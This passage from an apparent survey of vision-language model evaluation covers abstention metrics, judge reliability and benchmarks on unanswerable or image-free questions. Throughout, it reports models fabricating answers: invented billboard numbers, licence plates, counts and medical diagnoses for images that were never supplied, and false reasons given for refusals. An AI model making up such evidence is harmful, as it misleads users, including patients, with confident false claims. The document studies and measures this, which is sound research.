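AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff, so it is useful for comparing detectors but is a poor guide to how a finished system behaves. He and Chen tested a classifier that read the internal activations of a 7-billion-parameter model. Its scores put the questions in nearly the right order, with an AUROC of 91.8%, but the cutoff of 0.5 was in the wrong place, and the classifier got only 63.3% of the questions right.

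### Putting a price on wrong answers

A user who asks for an expiry date may mind a wrong answer much more than a refusal. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) brought two measures to VQA that separate these outcomes. *Coverage* is the share of all questions that the model answers, and *risk* is the error rate among those answers. A system that answers only when its confidence is above a threshold can usually lower its risk by raising the threshold, but its coverage falls too.

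A model with high accuracy may still have to abstain on most questions to keep its error rate low. Whitehead and colleagues found that the best VQA models of the time were more than 70% accurate on a standard benchmark. When these models used their own output probabilities to decide when to answer, they could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions while keeping the error rate on those answers to 1%.

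Such a figure, called coverage at a given risk, uses the threshold that gives the best result on the test data. A deployed system needs a threshold set in advance, and *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023) warns that a threshold that achieves a given risk on one kind of data may not do so on another. Testers can also summarise the trade-off between risk and coverage as the area under the risk-coverage curve. This is roughly the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

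*Effective reliability*, which Whitehead and colleagues introduced, combines coverage and risk in one number. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and an abstention earns 0. The score is the average over all items. If answers are either right or wrong, it can also be written as

effective reliability = coverage × (1 − (1 + c) × risk)

The score is therefore positive only if risk is below 1 / (1 + c). That limit is 50% at c = 1 and 25% at c = 3. The example model's risk is 38.5%, so its score is positive at c = 1 but negative at c = 3, where a model that abstained on every question would score higher.

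The choice of c can determine whether a stricter confidence threshold improves the score. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a stricter threshold lowered coverage from 98.7% to 63.7% and risk from 23.6% to 9.4%. By the formula above, both settings score 0.52 at c = 1, but at c = 3 the strict setting scores 0.40 and the lenient one 0.06.

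The score also depends on the mix of questions. Half of the 100-pair test is unanswerable, a far larger share than most products would receive. If only a tenth of the items were unanswerable and the model failed at the same rates on each kind, its effective reliability at c = 3 would be 0.33 instead of −0.35. To judge whether a model is worth deploying, a tester should first reweight the results to the expected mix.

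The original version of the measure gives partial credit. Whitehead and colleagues compare each answer with those of ten human annotators. An answer that at least four of them gave earns a full point, and one that one to three of them gave earns part of a point. Under their formula, an answer that matches a single annotator's earns 0.3 however high c is, while one that matches nobody's scores −c. A fabricated answer to an unanswerable pair can therefore earn credit if one annotator happened to guess the same thing.

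Effective reliability also gives the same 0 to the example model's 60 warranted refusals and its 10 needless ones. Zhang and colleagues propose *decision utility*, which gives a point for each correct answer and each warranted abstention. The score is (C + D) / N, or 70% for the example model. But decision utility gives 0 to both needless refusals and fabrications, which may do very different amounts of harm. A model that declined every question would also score 32.4% on the 512 VizWiz questions that Zhang and colleagues used, because 166 of them are unanswerable.

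They report both measures for this reason. Their methods improved effective reliability on VizWiz for all nine models, at penalties of c = 1, 10 and 100, compared with an earlier method that contrasts the model's predictions for the original image and a distorted one. The result at c = 100 is weak evidence of better judgment, because any model with a risk above about 1% scores below zero at that penalty and could improve by declining questions at random. At c = 1, declining questions at random helps only a model that is wrong more than half the time.

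The measures also differ in how they score a model that declines answerable questions it would otherwise get wrong. Suppose the example model declined the 10 answerable questions that it now gets wrong. Its effective reliability would rise from 0.15 to 0.20 at c = 1, and from −0.35 to −0.20 at c = 3. Its answer recall would fall from 90% to 80%, and its F1 from 70.6% to 66.7%. The harmonic mean and dual accuracy would stay the same.

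Answer recall suits tests of whether a model recognises missing evidence, because the label depends only on the image and the question. Effective reliability suits tests of whether users can trust the answers they receive, whatever the reason for a refusal. Decision utility can suit either kind of test, depending on the labels. In a dish-recognition test, Zhang and colleagues labelled an image for abstention if the model didn't rank the correct dish first and failed in all ten independent attempts. Under that rule, the correct response to the same photograph can be an answer for one model and an abstention for another.

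### Deciding whether a reply is an abstention

All of these scores depend on sorting replies into answers and abstentions. This is simple when the reply is a multiple-choice letter. It is harder when the reply expresses doubt but still gives an answer, as when a model asked for the jar's expiry date might reply, "The print is hard to read, but it's probably 12 May."

String matching needs the fewest resources. For open questions, a program might search for phrases such as "cannot tell" or "not visible". It would miss abstentions such as "the label is just a blur", and it would count "I cannot tell the month for certain, but the year is 2027" as an abstention.

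For multiple-choice questions, Miyai and colleagues use a narrower rule. The program records option A if the reply is just the letter, or the letter followed by text that doesn't mention another option. This avoids counting most abstentions as choices, but it can still misclassify a hedged reply. If the image shows two cups and the options are three, four and five, the reply "(A) three, although I can see only two" would count as choosing A.

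Replies that don't fit the pattern go to a language model judge. Miyai and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question, the options and the reply, and asked which option the reply most resembled. For absent-answer items, the judge's list also included the deleted correct option and an option for abstaining, and either counted as a success. The judge could also find no match, but it had to return a single letter, so a reply such as "none of these is right, but (b) is closest" had to count as either an abstention or a choice of (b). They also ran the judge at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness, so its verdict on a borderline reply could change between runs.

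He and Chen use Qwen3.6-27B to judge whether a reply refuses because the image lacks evidence. They removed the randomness, but the judge must still choose yes or no. Because the criterion specifies a reason for refusing, a strict judge may not count "I can't help with that" as an abstention. "There is no teapot in the picture" may count as an answer, since it corrects the question without refusing. A test with many false premises should include instructions for the judge on how to treat such corrections.

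There is little published evidence on how well these judges agree with people. Miyai and colleagues hand-rated 100 replies each from GPT-4V and LLaVA-NeXT-34B that string matching hadn't settled, and they describe the match with GPT-3.5 as "sufficiently high". Because they chose only unmatched replies, the check doesn't cover errors in the string matching. He and Chen report no such check of their judges. MoHoBench's annotators disagreed with each other about 5% of the time, so a judge could hardly be expected to disagree with people much less often.

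A judge can agree with people on most replies and still be poor at detecting abstentions. If a model abstains in 6% of its replies, a judge that labels every reply an answer will agree with people 94% of the time and miss every abstention. The open models abstained about that rarely when He and Chen asked questions without a hint. The useful figures are the share of abstentions identified by people that the judge also finds, and the share of replies the judge labels as abstentions that people agree are abstentions.

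The tester can give hedged replies a third label and calculate the scores twice, counting these replies first as abstentions and then as answers. If 8 of the example model's 60 refusals also contained a guess, its abstention recall would be 60% in the first calculation and 52% in the second. The tester also needs a rule for replies that the program can't parse. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* counts them as abstentions, while He and Chen count them as errors on UNK-VQA. The video test had only 3 such replies in 300, but if a model often broke the required format, counting those replies as abstentions would make it seem more cautious than it was.

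### Rotating the options

A model can also pass a multiple-choice item by luck or by favoring a certain letter. Miyai and colleagues therefore present each item several times, rotating the options by one place each time, and count a success only if the model is right every time. With four options and four presentations, a model that guessed independently each time would pass once in 256 attempts on average, and a model that always chose A would never pass.

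The rule also penalizes inconsistent abstention. If a model declines an item with three options in 80% of presentations, and these outcomes are independent, it passes all three rotations only 51% of the time. Hedged replies can also fail an item, because the judge may classify them as an abstention in one presentation and a choice in the next. Scores from rotated options therefore tend to underestimate how often a hedging model would abstain if asked once. A model that always refuses passes every rotation of an unsolvable item, so the solvable versions are still necessary.

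### When the refusal is right but the reason is wrong

One of He and Chen's questions is about the number on a blue billboard that is in the photograph but too distant and out of focus to read. Two of the methods they tested abstained, wrongly giving as the reason that the image showed no such billboard. Both replies count as correct abstentions under every measure in the table.

Under *content accuracy*, an answerable item passes if the answer is correct, and an unanswerable item passes only if the model declines and correctly explains what evidence is missing. If 15 of the example model's 60 refusals gave false reasons, its content accuracy would be (80 + 45) / 200, or 62.5%, compared with a decision utility of 70%.

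The stricter standard is justified because a false reason for abstaining is an invented claim about the image, and it can mislead the user as badly as an invented answer. A user told that the billboard is too far away can walk closer and take another photograph, but one told that there is no billboard will probably stop looking. A false reason may also mean that the model declined out of general caution, without identifying what evidence was missing.

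To measure content accuracy, He and Chen give a second judge, Qwen3.8-27B, a reference explanation for each unanswerable question. The judge decides whether the reply correctly identifies the missing evidence, under the instruction that "a refusal without a reason is no". With only one reference, the judge may reject other valid reasons. If a jar's label is both tiny and partly turned away, a reply could correctly cite either problem, but the reference might mention only one. The judge also isn't told to check whether the reply goes on to guess, so "the print is too small to read, but it's probably 12 May" could pass. Requiring replies to pass the first judge as well would catch some of these guesses.

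Content accuracy should be reported separately for answerable and unanswerable items. One method in He and Chen's comparison chose correctly between answering and declining on 81.33% of questions, but its content accuracy was 26.00%. The difference includes both wrong answers to answerable questions and false reasons for declining, and the combined score doesn't show how much each contributed.

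## What models do when the question cannot be answered

In early 2024, Miyai and colleagues tested several VLMs on the MM-UPD items without warning them that a question might have no right option. The table shows dual accuracy, with accuracy on the ordinary versions of the questions in brackets. LLaVA and CogVLM are open models, whose weights anyone can download. GPT-4V was OpenAI's main VLM at the time.

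| Model | Absent-answer | Incompatible-options | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.6% (74.4%) | 7.0% (70.8%) | 0.0% (68.8%) |
| CogVLM-17B | 0.5% (71.5%) | 0.5% (67.7%) | 0.0% (62.9%) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 18.3% (76.7%) | 31.4% (73.2%) | 29.8% (71.3%) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 53.2% (84.3%) | 56.7% (80.2%) | 53.4% (80.9%) |
| GPT-4V | 49.0% (80.0%) | 61.2% (75.8%) | 62.4% (75.3%) |

LLaVA-1.5 answered about three quarters of the ordinary questions correctly, but it hardly ever declined to answer when the correct option was removed. It seldom declined even when the options were nonsensical.

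Dual accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, so the figure in brackets is roughly a ceiling. GPT-4V fell 31 points short of its ceiling on absent-answer items and 13 short on mismatched pairs. The ceiling is only approximate because Miyai and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy with an extra instruction to reply with just the option's letter. They left this instruction out of the main test because it had made models much worse at declining in preliminary experiments. Of the two strongest models, GPT-4V had trouble comparing attributes and LLaVA-NeXT-34B had trouble locating objects.

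Newer models have since replaced all of these. In the 2025 version of their work, Miyai and colleagues still found that most models that scored adequately on existing benchmarks struggled with MM-UPD.

### What fabrications look like

Open questions reveal more of what a model invents than multiple-choice questions, where a fabricated answer is only a letter. When He and Chen asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B for the number on the distant, out-of-focus billboard described earlier, it gave one. They then asked again using visual contrastive decoding, which chooses each word by comparing the model's predictions for the clean image with those for a noisy copy. The model gave a different number, stating without qualification that the sign had a "6" on it.

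Another of their questions is about the objects reflected in a car's bodywork. The reflection is too unclear to count them, but some of the methods they compared still gave a definite count.

In the MoHoBench example about a shop's visitors, the answer "locals" differs from an invented billboard number because it rests on something visible, the lack of English signs. The inference is weak, since plenty of shops without English signs are full of tourists. Asking the model again might expose an invented number, because a guess can change between attempts, but it is less likely to expose the error about the shop, because the model could well reason the same way again.

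Users would be better protected if models at least sounded less sure when they were guessing. VAD-R, MoHoBench and MMOOC do not show whether they do, because none of the three tests had models state their confidence. Zhu and colleagues, who made MoHoBench, provide some indirect evidence from degraded images. They added two kinds of noise to 250 of the benchmark's images, used with 1,000 unanswerable questions, and tested five models on each kind. In all ten comparisons, the model declined less often than with the clean images, by 1.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing the contrast had a mixed effect on how often models declined, from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 4.2.

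MoHoBench suggests that a noisy picture may still contain enough recognisable patterns to make a model overconfident. However, the noise may also have hidden the evidence that the question was flawed. For example, one MoHoBench question asks how some elephants keep warm in a blizzard, and a model has to make out the landscape to object that there is no snow. A better test of overconfidence would use questions that can be answered from the clean picture but not from the noisy one.

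### Which questions models decline

MoHoBench reports an average abstention recall of 21.3% across 28 models. Its generous marking rule raises this average by also counting indirect refusals such as "This is a complex question…", while its filter for difficult questions lowers it.

Larger models did not reliably do better. QVQ-72B-Preview, with 72 billion parameters, had the lowest abstention recall (7.4%), and Llama-3.2-90B had the highest (55.3%). Phi-3.5-Vision, with only 4.2 billion, reached 30%. Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between size and recall when they left out OpenAI's models, so size accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Although Llama-3.2-90B declined often, it received the lowest scores of any model for the quality of its reasons and for general helpfulness.

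The type of question made a large difference. On the clean images in the noise experiment, the five models declined on average:

- 66.6% of questions with false premises
- 30.4% of questions that required outside context
- 12.2% of vague questions
- 3.5% of subjective or philosophical questions

The last figure conflicts with another MoHoBench result. Llama-3.2-90B was one of the five models, and subjective questions made up 31.2% of its refusals on the full benchmark. Given its overall recall, it must have declined about half of the subjective questions, which alone would bring the five-model average for those questions above 10%. The low figure matters little for assessing how models handle missing visual evidence, because answering a request for an opinion is usually reasonable. Without the subjective questions, the overall five-model average rises from 28% to 36%.

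Zhu and colleagues' MMOOC has no subjective category and presents each of its five unanswerable types in three formats. The table averages the abstention recall they published for 18 models.

| Why the question has no answer | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous image or wording | 28% | 30% | 40% |
| False premise | 40% | 17% | 55% |
| Uncertain spatial or physical relations | 15% | 52% | 17% |
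| Unclear symbols or logic | 24% | 23% | 29% |
| Missing background | 36% | 24% | 41% |

On open-ended questions, models were best at catching false premises, as in MoHoBench. They were worst at questions about spatial and physical relations, such as which of two cups is further back when the picture doesn't make the depth clear. On multiple-choice questions, the order was reversed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the listed answers help models notice spatial uncertainty. But the two formats use different questions, probably only about 50 of each type, which may explain some of the difference.

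The yes/no column probably understates how well the models did. For false premises, average abstention recall was 40%, but replies averaged 59 out of 100 for quality. The judges gave credit for recognising what was missing, even if the model did not decline outright, so a correction such as "No, there is no dog here" may score well for quality without counting as an abstention.

MMOOC's shuffled, mismatched pairs were easier. Models declined an average of 74% of the open-ended pairs, 62% of the multiple-choice pairs and 39% of the yes/no pairs. The yes/no results ranged from 0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 94% for GPT-4o. Many yes/no questions can still be answered after shuffling, which is why MM-UPD excluded questions that ask whether something is in the picture. If MMOOC's shuffled set contains many such questions, some of the apparent failures to decline are correct answers.

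These results are more trustworthy than most as a measure of what the models replied. People checked 2,000 of the responses and agreed with the automatic judges' verdicts on abstention 96.8% of the time and on the quality of the reasons 89.3% of the time.

### Answerable questions with distractions

A model could raise its abstention recall by declining anything that looks odd. MMOOC's distracting but answerable questions should reveal this. Zhu and colleagues report accuracy and reply quality for these questions, but not how often models declined them, so the results give only an upper limit on over-abstention.

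In the open-ended format, the 18 models averaged 77% accuracy when the question described the wrong scene, 70% when it contained a misleading premise, and 44% when only half of it had an answer. On half-answerable questions, they averaged 72% and 73% in the other two formats.

A model asked "What colour are the cups, and who washed them?" can fail by declining the whole question, naming the wrong colour, or naming the right colour but making up who washed them. Only the first of these failures is over-abstention. Strict marking may also account for some of the errors. OpenAI's o3 had an accuracy of 30% on questions of this kind, but the judges gave its replies an average of 58.5 out of 100, which suggests that many were partly right. To measure over-abstention separately, a tester would need to ask the same questions without the unanswerable half and count the refusals in both versions.

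A model could decline often and still answer fairly accurately. In the open-ended format, Gemma-4-26B declined 66% of the unanswerable questions, averaged across the five types, and answered 70% of the distracting ones correctly. Qwen3.5-27B declined less often (42%) but was more accurate on the distracting questions (79%), while LLaVA-1.5-7B was low on both measures (6% and 29%). Parameter count again did not reliably predict performance. Qwen3-VL-30B declined 28% of the unanswerable questions, while its 8-billion-parameter counterpart declined 47%.

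MMOOC also reports that two flagship models from early 2026, Claude-Opus-4.6 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, declined only 24% and 17% of the open-ended unanswerable questions, compared with 45% for the much older GPT-4o. These figures do not show that newer flagships fabricate more, because Claude-Opus-4.6 also did unexpectedly badly on open-ended questions with a misleading premise. It answered only 22% of them correctly, while Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, answered 68% correctly. Over-abstention is an unlikely explanation, since Claude-Opus-4.6 seldom declined even when it should have. It also got 82% of the yes/no versions right, so a problem with the format of its open-ended replies, or with their marking, seems more likely. Until someone explains these scores, they are weak evidence about either abstention or fabrication.

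### Answering a question and judging it

The clearest evidence that models can often recognise a question they shouldn't answer comes from VAD-R. He and Chen tested eleven models in two ways on the same 300 items, half of them unanswerable. For direct answering, they gave the model the image and the question. For explicit judgment, they added an instruction before the question: "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?" The model had to reply with just "yes" or "no".

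Answer recall has a slightly different meaning in the second test. The model gives no answers there, so answer recall is the share of answerable questions that the model judges answerable.

| Model | Direct: answer recall | Direct: abstention recall | Judgment: answer recall | Judgment: abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100.0% | 13.3% | 81.3% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100.0% | 18.5% | 76.8% | 90.1% |
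| Qwen3.6-27B | 100.0% | 23.3% | 86.0% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | 22.0% | 93.3% | 86.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 0.7% | 76.2% | 49.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 100.0% | 0.0% | 74.2% | 60.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 100.0% | 8.6% | 74.8% | 81.5% |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 100.0% | 4.6% | 55.0% | 91.4% |
| *Average of the open models* | 100.0% | 11.4% | 77.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 97.4% | 22.5% | 76.8% | 96.7% |
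| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 96.7% | 14.6% | 38.4% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100.0% | 11.9% | 90.1% | 89.4% |
| *Average of the closed models* | 98.0% | 16.3% | 68.4% | 94.9% |

When asked to answer directly, every model declined fewer than a quarter of the unanswerable questions. When asked to judge the same questions, the models recognised most of them as unanswerable, except LLaVA-1.5-7B, which recognised just under half.

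The three closed models lost very different amounts of answer recall in making this improvement. Gemini-3.8-Flash's abstention recall rose from 22.5% to 96.7%, while its answer recall fell by 20.6 points. GPT-5.4-mini's abstention recall rose by slightly more, from 11.9% to 89.4%, and its answer recall fell by only 9.9 points. Claude-Haiku-4.5 reached the highest abstention recall, but its answer recall fell by 58.3 points, to 38.4%.

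Much of Claude-Haiku-4.5's apparent gain therefore comes from saying "no" to most questions of either kind. Its accuracy at telling the two kinds apart rose from 55.6% to 68.5%, while GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 56.0% to 89.7%. Always giving the same verdict would score 50%. Measured by abstention recall alone, the two models' gains look similar, at 84.1 and 77.5 points.

The gap also depends on the visual skill that a question requires. This table averages abstention recall over all eleven models.

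| Skill | Unanswerable test items | Direct answering | Explicit judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 63 | 5% | 78% |
| Attributes, such as colour or material | 42 | 8% | 79% |
| Reading text and symbols | 21 | 18% | 96% |
| Locating objects | 24 | 39% | 91% |

When asked to answer directly, models did worst on counting, and none declined more than 13% of the unanswerable counting questions. GPT-5.4-mini declined only one of the 63. When asked to judge whether questions were answerable, it correctly classified all 63 as unanswerable and 56 of the 63 answerable counting questions as answerable. A greater general tendency to reject questions can't explain this result, because the model would then have rejected many more of the answerable ones.

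Models may be especially prone to answer counting questions because a plausible number is always available. These questions make up 42% of the test, which lowers the overall result. Under direct answering, the eleven models averaged about 13% abstention recall, but would average about 17% if each skill were weighted equally.

Models differed in ways the averages do not show. The four Qwen models declined between 67% and 71% of the unanswerable questions about location, while both LLaVA models and mPLUG-Owl2 declined none. Gemini-3.8-Flash declined the most questions about text and symbols, 10 of 21. With only 21 questions, each one changes a model's rate by nearly five percentage points.

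### How much of the gap is real

He and Chen conclude that the models detect when evidence is missing but fail to act on it. They support this with measurements of the models' activations, but the two sets of replies have to be assessed first, without those measurements.

Asking for a short answer could discourage a model from explaining that it can't answer, as the instruction to reply with just a letter did in MM-UPD. He and Chen probably didn't ask for short answers, because the prompt they print for direct answering contains only the question. One part of their appendix says that direct answering "generates a concise response", but this probably describes the replies. If they did ask for brevity, their figures for direct answering would be too low for a model in ordinary use.

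**The difference between the two tasks.** The judgment prompt asks whether a viewer can *reliably* answer, a stricter standard than many users have in mind. Someone asked how many geese are in a distant flock might say "about forty" and also agree, without contradiction, that nobody could count them reliably. The judge would probably count "about forty, but they are hard to make out" as an answer. He and Chen do not report how many replies were hedged this way. It would be a real failure for a model to judge the flock uncountable and still answer "forty-three" without a hedge, but their scores don't separate this from the careful estimate.

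Qwen3.6-27B checked the unanswerable labels, classified the direct replies and was one of the eleven models tested. Its scores have little effect on the gap between direct answering and explicit judgment. The other seven open models average 9.7% and 75.3%, respectively. If all four Qwen models are left out, the averages are 3.5% and 70.7%.

Its role as the judge of replies could matter more, but it would have had to miss about 85% of the open models' abstentions to produce the whole gap. That is hard to believe because many refusals are as plain as "I cannot answer."

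The most serious problem is that the model helped choose the questions. It had already confirmed every unanswerable question in the test, so other VLMs, especially related ones, are likely to recognise the same questions as unanswerable when He and Chen ask them for a judgment. The selection did not make the questions easier to decline under direct answering, so it probably raised the judgment scores and widened the gap. Measuring the size of this effect would require a set of questions that people had labelled independently.

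Wrong labels, like the 6 that the expert found among 100 test questions, can lower a model's scores. But they can't easily explain why results differ so much between the two tests, which use the same questions and labels. They also can't explain why Claude-Haiku-4.5 rejected more than 60% of the answerable questions. Several published percentages fit 151 questions of each kind better than 150, but the difference is too small to affect any of these comparisons.

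How often models abstain may depend on what kind of evidence is missing. About half of VAD-R's unanswerable questions concern details that are too small, and few concern absent objects, so its low direct scores apply mainly to questions about things that are partly visible. In MMOOC, models declined 55% of open-ended questions with false premises and 74% of open-ended mismatched pairs, far more than the 11% and 16% in VAD-R. The benchmarks used different models and judges, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a model that answers questions about tiny details it can't make out won't necessarily describe a race when shown a photograph of a kitchen.

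VAD-R does not include a flagship model. Its closed models are the smaller, cheaper ones in their companies' ranges, and its open models have at most 27 billion parameters. MMOOC does include a flagship, but the strange scores of Claude-Opus-4.6 on answerable questions make its results hard to use. Neither benchmark covers the flagships released later in 2026. Someone who plans to deploy one of those models can repeat the comparison with a few hundred labelled pairs, asking each question once on its own and once with the judgment prompt.

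## Questions about an image that was never supplied

After a failed upload, a model may receive the question "What is the expiry date on this jar?" with no photograph attached. This is the most extreme kind of missing evidence and the easiest to label, because any date the model reports is invented. Building VAD-R, by contrast, required deciding which details were too small to read.

Questions in a no-image test must depend on an image. A model could reasonably try to answer "What phase is the moon in?" without one, because the question could be about tonight's sky. The test also needs answerable cases, which testers can add by asking the same questions with the images attached.

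### What models describe

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, built a test of this kind called Phantom-0, with 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, on subjects such as X-rays, number plates, floor plans and paintings. They sent the questions without images to some of the strongest models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave no other instructions, except to add "Answer based on the image" where a question could be read as a general one. They call a reply a *mirage* if it describes a nonexistent image without expressing doubt. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time.

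The details were often specific. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, each citing structures that supported its answer. Three models asked about the same "celestial object" answered Mars, Saturn and the Moon.

These examples leave little doubt that the behavior is real, but the 60% figure is approximate. GPT-5 judged the replies, and any reply it didn't flag as mentioning a missing image or expressing uncertainty counted as a mirage. An empty reply or a safety refusal could count as one, while a reply that invented a fracture but said "possibly" might not. Asadi and colleagues don't report checking the judge against human ratings.

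They then repeated the test with an instruction of a kind evaluators commonly use: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." With this instruction, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. A developer might well add such a line to reduce fabrication, but it implies that there is visual evidence to use.

Models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the API, which other software uses to send requests to the models. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the apps have extra safeguards. When they put "Number of attachments: 1" before the question, models did about as badly in the apps as through the API. Because that statement was false, the test partly measured whether a model would contradict its input. But ordinary software can make the same false statement if it counts the files a user selected and one is then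 lost.

### Invented diagnoses

In the medical experiment, Asadi and colleagues made a similar false statement, telling Gemini-3-Pro that there was one attachment, and asked it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times each, with different random seeds, for a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity), a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology image. "Normal" was among the most common results, but the model named a disease more often. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment.

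The experiment covers only one model, and its prompt asks for a diagnosis, which may itself make the model more likely to name a disease. The results also can't show how often the model reported that the image was missing, because Asadi and colleagues grouped those replies with safety refusals and empty replies.

The skew towards disease would cause needless alarm, but an invented "normal" could be worse. A patient who receives a false cancer diagnosis will probably see a doctor, who will look at the real image, while one who receives a false all-clear may not see a doctor at all. On Phantom-0, GPT-5 described a nonexistent chest X-ray in full and reported no acute abnormality.

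### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six established image and video benchmarks with the visual material removed. On average, models kept about 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with it. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

For three benchmarks, they also report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images. The "share kept" in the table below is calculated from those counts. The last column relates to a cleaning procedure described later.

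| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Cleaned set, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 39.1% |
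| | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 72.8% |

The nine shares average 63%, and Gemini-3-Pro's are much lower than the others. The counts also conflict with the paper's claim that every model's accuracy without images exceeded its gain from adding them. Gemini-3-Pro scored 32% on MicroVQA without images and gained 37 points with them, and on MedXpertQA-MM it scored 38% and gained 40 points. The counts and the claim may come from different runs.

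The share of accuracy that a model keeps without images also includes lucky guesses. On a yes/no benchmark, a model that scored 70% with images and guessed at random without them would keep 71% of its accuracy. MedXpertQA-MM has five options per question, so guessing gives 20%. Subtracting this from the scores with and without images lowers the share kept from 67% to 52% for GPT-5.1 and from 49% to 31% for Gemini-3-Pro. The models still did much better than guessing without images.

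Some of that success is legitimate, because many medical questions describe the patient's case in words. Some of it probably comes from familiarity with the benchmarks. Without images, Gemini-3-Pro did better when the prompt named the benchmark, which Asadi and colleagues attribute to patterns and leaked questions in its training data. They also trained a small text-only model (3 billion parameters) on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat the leading VLMs, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. Like the results of question-only probes used to find shortcuts, this result shows what a model can learn from a benchmark's wording when trained on that benchmark.

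None of these scores measures abstention. The multiple-choice prompts told the model that it "MUST select exactly one answer", so it could decline only by disobeying the prompt. The results still matter to someone building an abstention test, because if a model can answer a question correctly without the image, its correct answer with the image doesn't show that it used the image.

### Removing questions that models can answer blind

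Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for removing such questions from a benchmark:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. As an optional extra, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any available training set, and remove whatever it answers correctly.
4. Compare the models on the remaining questions, with images.

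Without the optional step, the procedure left 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions, 514 of MedXpertQA-MM's 2,000 and 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730.

Removing every question that at least one model answers correctly without the image would discard many questions even from a benchmark that was impossible to answer blind. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. Asadi and colleagues caution that a high removal rate does not prove that a benchmark is bad. A tester could lose fewer questions to lucky guesses by asking each one several times with the options rotated, and removing it only if a model is right every time.

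The remaining questions are also unusually hard, because every model answered them incorrectly from the text alone. A model that ignored the images and repeated those answers would score zero. This probably explains why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The cleaned scores are therefore too harsh to measure how well a model sees, and Asadi and colleagues recommend them only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

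Cleaning swapped second and third place on two of the three benchmarks, but the gaps after cleaning were only about ten questions on MedXpertQA-MM and five on MMMU-Pro, which could be chance. Gemini-3-Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after cleaning.

### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark makers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks in the table when it was told that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without these instructions in 23 subjects, better with them in 5, and equally well in 2.

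This is good evidence that asking a model to guess fails to identify some questions it can answer without the image. Anyone screening a benchmark for such questions should omit the image without mentioning that it is missing.

Asadi and colleagues also infer that the model has at least two "operating regimes": a cautious one for guessing, and another in which it behaves as though an image exists and draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. The experiment can't establish this. The added text stated that the image was missing, but it also requested a guess and a written reason, and it contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still instructed the model to answer from the image. Any of these changes might lower accuracy. Adding them one at a time and repeating the test on other models would help separate the explanations. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine the model's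 internal workings and that their account of the mechanism is an inference.

### Charts with the images deleted

OpenAI ran its own missing-image test by removing all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and measuring how often a model answered anyway. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a rate of 87% for o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, and 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI's launch announcement gives the o3 figure as 86.7%.

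The fall followed training aimed at this problem, in which OpenAI removed important content, such as images, from some requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. The 9% therefore shows that the training worked on a test much like the training, but GPT-5 may not notice a missing image in other settings. Asadi and colleagues list it among the models with high mirage rates on Phantom-0. Differences in the questions, reasoning settings and scoring may all contribute to the contrast between the two results.

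The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), published with GPT-5.2, splits the test by how strictly the prompt controls the reply's format.

| Reasoning model | August 2025 test | December 2025, strict format | December 2025, lenient format |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | – | – |
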